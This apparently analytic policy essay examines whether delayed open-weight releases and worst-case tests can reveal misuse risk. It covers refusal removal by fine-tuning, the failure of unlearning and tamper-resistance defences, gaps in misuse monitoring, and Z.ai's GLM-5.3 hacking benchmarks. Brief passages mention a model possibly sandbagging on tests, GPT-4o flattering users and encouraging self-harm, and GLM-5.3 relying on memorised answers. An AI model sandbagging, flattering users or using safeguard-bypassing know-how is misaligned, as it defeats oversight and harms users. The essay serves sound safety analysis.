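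With one million users and monitoring that catches one misuser in ten, the bound is 3/(0.1 × 1,000,000), or 30 misusers per million users. This is because 30 misusers, each with a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, would all escape with probability 0.9^30, or about 4 percent.

| Share of misusers caught | Bound with 100,000 users | Bound with 1 million users | Bound with 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
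| 100% | 30 per million | 3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| 10% | 300 per million | 30 per million | 3 per million |
| 1% | 3,000 per million | 300 per million | 30 per million |

Catching ten times as large a share of misusers therefore improves the bound as much as having ten times as many users. Whether 30 per million is low enough depends on what each misuser could do. At that rate, ten million later users could include 300 misusers. That would be low enough if they all wrote spam, but not if even one could start an epidemic.

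A large service will probably catch at least one misuser. If it catches five, the 3 in the formula becomes about 10.5, and the bound in the example rises to 105 per million. Given how much misuse Anthropic and OpenAI report, a developer that finds none among a million users should suspect that its monitoring is missing some.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using this kind of outside knowledge rather than the rule alone. They also warn that a cautious upper bound can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. For example, after a trial with only 10,000 users and s = 0.1, the bound would be 3,000 per million. A developer that treated this as its best estimate would conclude that the model attracts a great deal of misuse, when the bound is high because the trial had few users.

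### What the bound assumes

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, notes that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Accounts on an AI service are not independent. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A developer that counts accounts may therefore set N too high or too low.

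The value of s is harder to establish. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed do not help, because nobody knows how many similar accounts Anthropic missed. A developer could hire people to pose as misusers and count how many its monitoring catches, but this would measure s only for misusers who behave like the testers.

The formula also uses a single s for everyone, although the most capable misusers are probably the hardest to catch. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk accounts often looked ordinary in the type and number of attack techniques they used. Suppose monitoring catches half of all amateur misusers but no government agents. If it detected no misuse among a million users, the developer could then infer an upper bound of 6 amateur misusers per million, but no upper bound for government agents.

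Finally, the developer has to decide what counts as misuse. Anthropic found two researchers who were redesigning toxins or building a catalogue of venoms, work that could lead to painkillers or poisons. Its biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it was built to stop novices from making known weapons. Another company that defined misuse differently could have recorded a different amount of it from the same requests.

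### Why the bound does not carry over to published weights

Even if all these assumptions held, the bound would apply only to people who used the monitored service. Someone planning a crime can avoid that service or wait until the weights can be downloaded. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mentions that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. But the report is about two apparent influence operations from China that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not tell why their operators had preferred it.

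Many misusers evidently accept the risk of being watched if the service is useful enough. But they have much less reason to accept it if the developer has announced that it will release the weights in a few weeks. If nine out of ten would-be misusers wait, the rate of misuse after release could be ten times the rate observed before it, and the bound in the example would rise from 30 to 300 per million. The developer can't correct for this, because people who stay away don't appear in its logs.

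Misusers who do use the closed model may show the developer only part of what they are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. They could use the monitored model for the harmless steps and other models for the suspicious ones.

The model a developer observes also runs behind filters. The bird-flu researcher was planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals, and because Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. Because the filters worked, Anthropic could not learn from the logs what the researcher might have achieved with a stronger model and no filters. A developer has to remove the safeguards itself and test the model directly to learn what the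 model would do once a downloader has switched the filters off.

The same problem makes it hard to interpret how little misuse Anthropic has reported of its strongest models. Its September 2026 report found only one case of misuse of the Fable or Mythos models, in which someone tried to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But these models had stronger safeguards, and Mythos was not available to the general public. Although their record is good evidence for restricting access, it is poor evidence of what people would do if they had the weights.

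A published model can also become more capable as people build new tools for it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Guru and colleagues later gave the maximum score of 100 on their risk scale. The attackers used 30 known techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. The attackers differed in their scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps in sequence. It let Claude search a network for weaknesses, exploit them and use stolen passwords with little human direction.

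By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it had investigated, partly because anyone could download similar frameworks. Someone who watched a model before these tools became common would have underestimated what it could do with them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that fine-tuning a model on a few examples, or having it reason for longer, can also raise its performance well above what the developer advertised.

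Some harms also take longer to prepare than a closed period lasts. One attacker went from a stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, but the bird-flu project was still in a very early phase after several weeks of work with Claude, and the Kenyan political operation was preparing for an election in 2027. A developer might recognise such preparations in its logs, but it can't conclude that nobody is planning an epidemic or a stolen election just because neither has happened within a few weeks.

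### What supporters expect from observation

Casper and colleagues want developers to use a closed period to look for unexpected uses, study possible harms, and adjust both the safeguards and the release plan while they still can. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can watch how people adopt the model at each step. Supporters of staged release can make this case even if the closed period doesn't measure the rate of future misuse.

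Watching how a closed model is used works best for finding accidental harm. Casper and colleagues describe a case from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators later found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version.

People who suffer accidental harm usually have no reason to hide from the developer or wait for the weights, so they resemble later users much more closely than criminals do. The statistical bound is therefore more useful for accidental harm, although the developer will still miss harms that users don't recognise or report. The developer can also expect to see the common kinds of deliberate misuse, because many ordinary scammers and hackers use monitored services.

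Observation can also reveal things nobody would have thought to test for. A person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same person also asked it to edit status reports about other covert operations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI took the reports as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

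Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that classifiers alone can't separate beneficial from harmful work in advanced biology, and that such abilities can be offered safely only to verified users. A developer that reached this conclusion during a closed period could still decide not to publish the weights.

The developer can also make the closed period more like open release. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. Outsiders would have some of the weights, but the developer could still cut off service. However, attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and constantly exchanging data slows the model down.

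Hosted fine-tuning is closer to being practical. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer preparing to publish the weights would usually not want to restrict the training data that customers upload. Without those restrictions, the developer could see more realistic misuse, examine the altered models and delete them if necessary. It would have to tolerate some abuse on its own servers. It would also need to relax the filters on the altered models' answers, or it would still be observing a restricted system.

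Casper and colleagues expect that misusers would have little or no reason to disguise harmful training data on such a service, because the developer would not block it. That seems too optimistic for serious crimes, because the developer would still have the training data and perhaps the customer's name, and could give both to the police.

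## Can tests show what the weights make possible, and can safeguards be made to last?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can alter the model on its own servers, much as a misuser might, and measure how dangerous the result is. This worst-case test can show what the model would do without its safeguards, which usage logs can't. But the test is useful only if the developer tries about as hard as an attacker would and can act on a bad result.

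### Why the version with safeguards is the wrong one to test

Developers have usually tested the model they were about to publish, with its refusals in place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three large open-weight developers had disclosed. Meta mentioned evaluations for chemical and biological weapons but gave no methods or results. Alibaba reported that its Qwen-2.5 models rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1, though it has since tested models without the filters of its own service. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

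To measure how much this matters, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and from Qwen-2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). One method needed only 51 training examples, and another needed no training at all.

For biology, they asked each model 283 questions about biological weapons and counted how often it complied. They also gave it the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test that uses harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough score for how much dangerous help the model would provide. A model that answers 80 percent of the test correctly scores 0.04 if it complies with 5 percent of dangerous requests and 0.76 if it complies with 95 percent.

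With their safeguards, most Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. With the safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95 percent, and scores increased with model size because larger models contain more knowledge. Accuracy on the biology test was about 55 percent for the smallest model and 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. A developer that tested only the safeguarded versions could have concluded that its largest model was about as safe as its smallest.

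The score is crude. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right, so 55 percent is less impressive than it looks. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a model may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on the harmless ones, in which case the score is too high. The gap widened with size in both model families, but they tested only two.

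The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a later evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, was a few months behind the best closed models in capability but much further behind in safety. Z.ai could improve the safety result by training the model to refuse more often. This would help against casual misuse, but the improved result would show little about what the model can do once somebody has removed the refusals.

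Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a company could unintentionally publish an unsafe derivative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closed models share this weakness if the developer sells fine-tuning, and cites an attack that worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a good reason to run worst-case tests on closed models too, but if such a test finds a serious risk, the developer of a closed model can stop selling fine-tuning.

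### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in July 2025. A few days before the planned date, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release, saying the company needed time for more safety tests and could not pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the models on 5 August.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss. OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could alter gpt-oss extensively but could not train an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI played this attacker, using its own best training methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

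The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a good score. They first brought the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero, without reducing its general abilities. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they trained it on specialist data and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They left out a third field, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that a little more training would not change this.

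OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To see how close gpt-oss came to that rating, Wallace and colleagues compared it with human experts and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below High. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to estimate the marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as how much a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

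| Biology test | What the model has to do | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about unwritten know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
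| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in experiments whose protocols are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

On the long written questions, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than the human experts. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had added training data to address that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The gap between the altered gpt-oss and o3 was therefore smaller on these outside tests than on OpenAI's own.

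The comparison with other open models was slightly biased against gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not train the other models to be dangerous or give them all the same tools, so those models' scores understate what an attacker could get from them. When the researchers compared the published gpt-oss with the other open models, without browsing, another model already did about as well on most tests.

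In cybersecurity the extra training achieved little. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues also built five simulated networks to test whether a model could carry out an attack from start to finish, and no model succeeded in any of them without hints. The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked knowledge of hacking. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably attract attention on a live system.

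### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. One of them was METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It received an early draft, a description of the training data and records from a trial on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table shows eight. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other.

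In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an early draft from its public account. METR also notes that the imagined attacker did not represent some plausible cases. For example, a biology start-up with more money than that attacker might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which other people could then misuse without paying for the training.

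OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. According to Wallace and colleagues, the results contributed to the decision to publish. METR considered that OpenAI had only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to state clearly what would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them. So, as with GPT-2, outsiders can't tell which result would have stopped the release.

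Wallace and colleagues call the marginal risk small but warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If every developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the best open model could eventually become very dangerous without any single release seeming like a large step. The comparison with o3 guards against this to some extent because OpenAI had judged o3 against a fixed danger threshold. But this works only if the threshold stays the same as models improve, which is difficult to check while it is secret.

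### What a worst-case test can miss

OpenAI's test was probably stronger than most attackers' first attempts, since few attackers have its training software or its staff. But attackers have more time, and they can use methods developed after the model's release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple scaffolding and a small set of training data, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The cyber result may be the most fragile, because better scaffolding might correct some of the clumsiness that held the model back.

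A developer with fewer resources may lack the skill to make its model dangerous and mistake its own failure for evidence that the model is safe. Casper and colleagues report that an attack's outcome can depend on technical settings and the choice of training data, and that a safeguard may withstand one kind of modification but fail against another. Most studies have tested only fine-tuning, though people also merge, compress and edit models. Testing every combination would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which ones a developer can safely leave out.

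Most of the biology tests also substitute harmless questions for dangerous ones, and none of them shows that a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory. A model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose. Training the model on the dangerous task should make this less likely, because the training rewards it for doing well, but Wallace and colleagues do not list the problem among their study's limitations.

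Despite these weaknesses, recent work largely agrees that developers should run such tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

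Developers also need to decide how much danger is acceptable. Tse and colleagues argue that this level should be different for open weights, because most of the developer's controls stop working after publication. They propose setting the margin of safety based on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what abilities it would give them and how well society could cope. They add that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models did not yet exist.

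A worst-case test doesn't require a closed period. OpenAI ran its tests on gpt-oss before anyone outside the company could use the model. A closed period can still improve the tests, because outside experts have more time to take part and the developer may notice dangers in the usage logs that it had not thought of. But a developer short of time would learn more about the worst possible misuse by spending a few weeks seriously trying to make the model dangerous than by collecting logs for a few more weeks.

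### Safeguards added to a finished model

If the test finds a danger, the developer can keep the model behind its API, where filters may be enough. If it still wants to publish the weights, it has to change them in a way that lasts after other people modify them.

The easiest change is to train the model to refuse more often. This keeps casual users from getting dangerous answers, but the gpt-oss tests show that it does little against a capable attacker. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 are a recent example.

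Unlearning is more ambitious because it tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, rather than just stop the model from revealing it. In practice the knowledge often seems to remain in the weights. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), people have recovered supposedly erased information by rephrasing a question, by fine-tuning on dangerous material and even by fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues found that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the best refusal training and unlearning. A step is one update of the weights, usually based on several examples.

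Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for such attacks, for instance by attacking it during training and adjusting the weights to make the attack less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and claimed it was the first to survive the rigorous attacks its inventors tried. Other researchers later found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks, so O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison. It was also expensive and difficult to get right.

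This has happened to other defences too. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Each step covers several examples, so the difference is smaller than it looks, but several hundred steps still take little compute.

Some attackers may not need to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models with recent defences against fine-tuning. On three collections of harmful requests, simple, well-known attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. The defences had protected the models mainly against the kind of attack they were designed for.

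### Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start

A model might be harder to corrupt if it had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, a program searched the training documents for terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon. The stricter version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in the final phase. A more selective version used a classifier in the final phase to put harmless documents back. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training a model.

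The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that did not let them compare the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the dangerous knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject.

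The models were small by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make them competitive. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which a determined amateur could rent. Casper and colleagues, who include both lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, concede that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether an attacker would struggle to get the necessary training data.

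Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer to a question, the filtered models could answer it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model may add little danger, because someone who can find the passage could read it without the model. That seems right for simple facts, but a model could still help a novice who has found twenty papers and can't work out which matter.

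OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology. Halving the data is much milder than removing every suspicious document, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it shows that a developer can't assume its filtering has worked.

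The way a developer filters training data also affects other safeguards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Models trained with only the dangerous tokens removed could still recognise the subject almost as well as ordinary models, and learned to refuse questions about it more reliably. Models trained with whole documents removed had difficulty learning which requests to refuse.

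*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes beyond filtering by having a model actively suppress a subject throughout training, with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Developers would not want to remove medicine from a real model, and it is unclear how well the method would work on a narrower subject or a much larger model.

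The most serious challenge to *Deep Ignorance* came in October 2026, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the same models for 293 steps. Before attacking some of the models, they changed the weights in a way that took little compute and left the models' answers unchanged.

| Model attacked | Accuracy on the questions used in the attack | Accuracy on other questions |
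|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, prepared to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, prepared to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With the preparation, the filtered model learned the attack questions as well as the unfiltered one. A similar change made the unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one, even though it had learned all the dangerous material. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. They also give a simple mathematical example of a model that contains no information about a task but learns it in a single step. Removing knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that relearning it will be slow.

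Their experiment doesn't fully support such a strong conclusion about filtering. On questions not used in the attack, the filtered model still trailed by 6 points, down from about 15. Rosati and colleagues ran each attack only three times and trained the models on test questions for far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues had trained theirs on scientific papers. Still, an attacker could use the same preparation, so a developer can no longer treat the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* as a dependable minimum for an attack.

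Filtering works best when the developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues find it more promising for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for habits such as toxic language. Cybersecurity is especially hard because defenders need to understand the same flaws as attackers. A developer that advertises a downloadable model with reduced hacking ability should therefore show that further training doesn't restore the ability and that the model is still useful for finding and repairing flaws, since a low hacking score on the published version isn't evidence of either.

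### What a developer can fix in a few weeks

A developer can add refusals or try unlearning within a few weeks, but attackers can often undo both with little effort. Filtering the training data seems to last longer, though nobody knows how much longer against a well-prepared attacker, and the developer has to do it before or during training. If a danger first appears in the closed period, the developer would have to filter the data and retrain the model, and a three-week gap like Mistral's is much too short for that.

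*Beyond Data Filtering* explores a possible way around this. The developer trains the model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in particular weights, which the developer can later remove. It could then offer the complete model through its API and, if the closed period went badly, delete those weights before publication. But the developer would have to choose the subject before training, so the method can't help with a danger nobody expected. If such a danger appeared, a developer that didn't want to retrain the model could either keep it closed or publish it with safeguards it has good reason to think will fail.

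## What did the two-week delay of GLM-5.3 achieve?

In August 2026, Z.ai found that its new model GLM-5.3 was better at breaking into software than the company had expected, so it held back the weights for two weeks before publishing them. Several outside groups tested the model afterwards, so we can compare what Z.ai did during the delay with what the tests found.

### Fourteen days in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws.

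Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 during the delay. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that they had access through Z.ai's API, a subscription for programmers called the GLM Coding Plan, and the company's coding agent, ZCode. Van Weelie (2026), in *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3*, says that access at launch was through the subscription and the agent rather than a public API. In both accounts, the requests went to Z.ai. Other hosts had to wait, including Qubrid AI (2026), a launch partner, which told its customers that Z.ai had put the release behind a "safety evaluation window".

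Z.ai therefore probably held nearly all the records of how people used the model. But the stated purpose of the delay was to test and harden GLM-5.3, not to learn from its users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. It calls Z.ai's restrictions temporary, in contrast to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

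Z.ai had also left a short gap before publishing the weights of its previous model, GLM-5.2. It offered that model to subscribers on 13 June, as Dataconomy reported, and released the weights three days later. A safety explanation is therefore needed only for the extra length of the GLM-5.3 delay.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company, gives the date as 25 August. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's Hugging Face page, has an identifier that encodes a creation time on 25 August, so Z.ai may have set up the page that day and made it public three days later.

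### The scores and the list of flaws

Z.ai published the model's results on several tests of hacking ability at launch.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in open-source software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a given flaw into a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | Complete as many of 869 exploitation tasks as possible | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |
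| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | The same | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

In Z.ai's comparison, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). It was far behind them on ExploitGym, where they completed 247 and 293 tasks with the longer budget. noze notes that Z.ai did not list these two among the models it itself ran on ExploitGym, so their numbers come from elsewhere. Z.ai also adjusted the time budget for the speed at which each model's service produces text, so the hours are not clock hours.

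CyberGym does not measure the ability to find vulnerabilities, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains. KIberblick's later *GLM-5.3* (2026) therefore reads too much into the benchmark when it concludes from these results that the model is first-rate at finding flaws but worse than the best closed models at writing the finished attack.

Memorised code may also have raised GLM-5.3's CyberGym score. Z.ai had removed the software's version history and blocked most of the internet so that the model could not look up answers, but neither step removes what a model remembers from training. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had deliberately put into open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code played a part in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular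 examined, though in some it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may affect the absolute scores more than the ranking.

The improvement over GLM-5.2 is striking because the two models share a base. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's statement that the entire gain came from more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. Z.ai thus more than doubled the ExploitBench score of a model whose weights had been public since June. Few outsiders could afford the same training, but the result shows how much it can improve a published model.

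Z.ai had also worked with security teams in China to look for flaws in real software. After experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates, the total was 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity. The affected software included operating systems, browser engines and network protocols. Such counts depend heavily on expert review. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 crashes, but manual inspection showed that only 9 were previously unknown vulnerabilities.

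Z.ai set up a public ledger to track each finding. At launch, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them, about 2 percent, and kept the rest under embargo while it notified the projects. Even if it had disclosed ten times as many by 28 August, more than three quarters would still have been secret when the weights came out. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't repair it. A model that found these flaws once can probably find many of them again for somebody else, so the delay was too short to deal with the dangers that Z.ai itself had documented.

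### What changed before publication

Z.ai has not shown what the two weeks changed. IT之家 quotes the company as saying it added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities. But noze's review of the materials released with the weights describes a licence and detailed benchmark notes, and mentions no safety evaluation results.

The cyber scores that KIberblick took from the model card after publication match those Z.ai had announced on 14 August. Z.ai may simply have copied the old scores. If it did retest the published version, the hardening had not reduced the model's hacking ability.

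Z.ai could still have used the delay to make the model refuse more often. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported that, by mid-August, Z.ai said it had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It wanted these measures to stop attacks while allowing people to fix bugs, teach cybersecurity and carry out authorised tests. Without figures from before and after the delay, nobody outside the company can tell whether the refusals in the published weights were stronger on 28 August than on 14 August.

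Z.ai's published model refused none of Irregular's tasks, which involved attacking simulated networks. Yet the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in Anthropic's tests the unaltered model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did. The difference is probably due to the kind of request, since a simulated attack can look like authorised security testing, which Z.ai wanted to permit.

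### The licence

Z.ai added one new control with the weights, a condition in the licence. Companies that let others run or fine-tune the model as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if they and their affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. noze found that the rest of the licence follows the very permissive MIT licence almost word for word, so people may modify, republish and sell the model.

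The review requirement is an odd way to prevent misuse because it applies only to the largest cloud companies, which have the most staff and experience for catching abusive customers. A small host that doesn't vet its customers can offer the model without a review, and a criminal can run it on a rented server without one. The review might lead a large host to add filters, but it might equally give Z.ai a say over its biggest potential competitors in selling the model. Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence, with no review requirement.

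Z.ai also did not check who was downloading the models. Its Hugging Face page has no approval step. By 2 September, the site had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of the Flash model.

### The US government's assessment

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US standards institute NIST and tests AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's estimate that the model was around four months behind the leading US systems.

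CAISI had made a similar finding about the previous model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. If both estimates are right, Z.ai's lag stayed about the same over the summer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months. It also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, but it compares models on Epoch's own index of cyber benchmarks.

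The size of such a gap depends on which version of the closed models is tested. When CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July, they switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes its results as preliminary and based on a small set of public and private benchmarks. If CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in the same way, the four-month figure measures the gap between laboratories. It may then understate the step forward that GLM-5.3 offered ordinary attackers, who could use the US models only with their safeguards on.

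### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. It competes with Z.ai, sells only closed models and had restricted its most capable hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. According to Tom's Hardware, it was also considering a stock market listing. It therefore had a commercial interest in showing that a competitor's open model was dangerous, and a reason to defend its own policy of restricted release.

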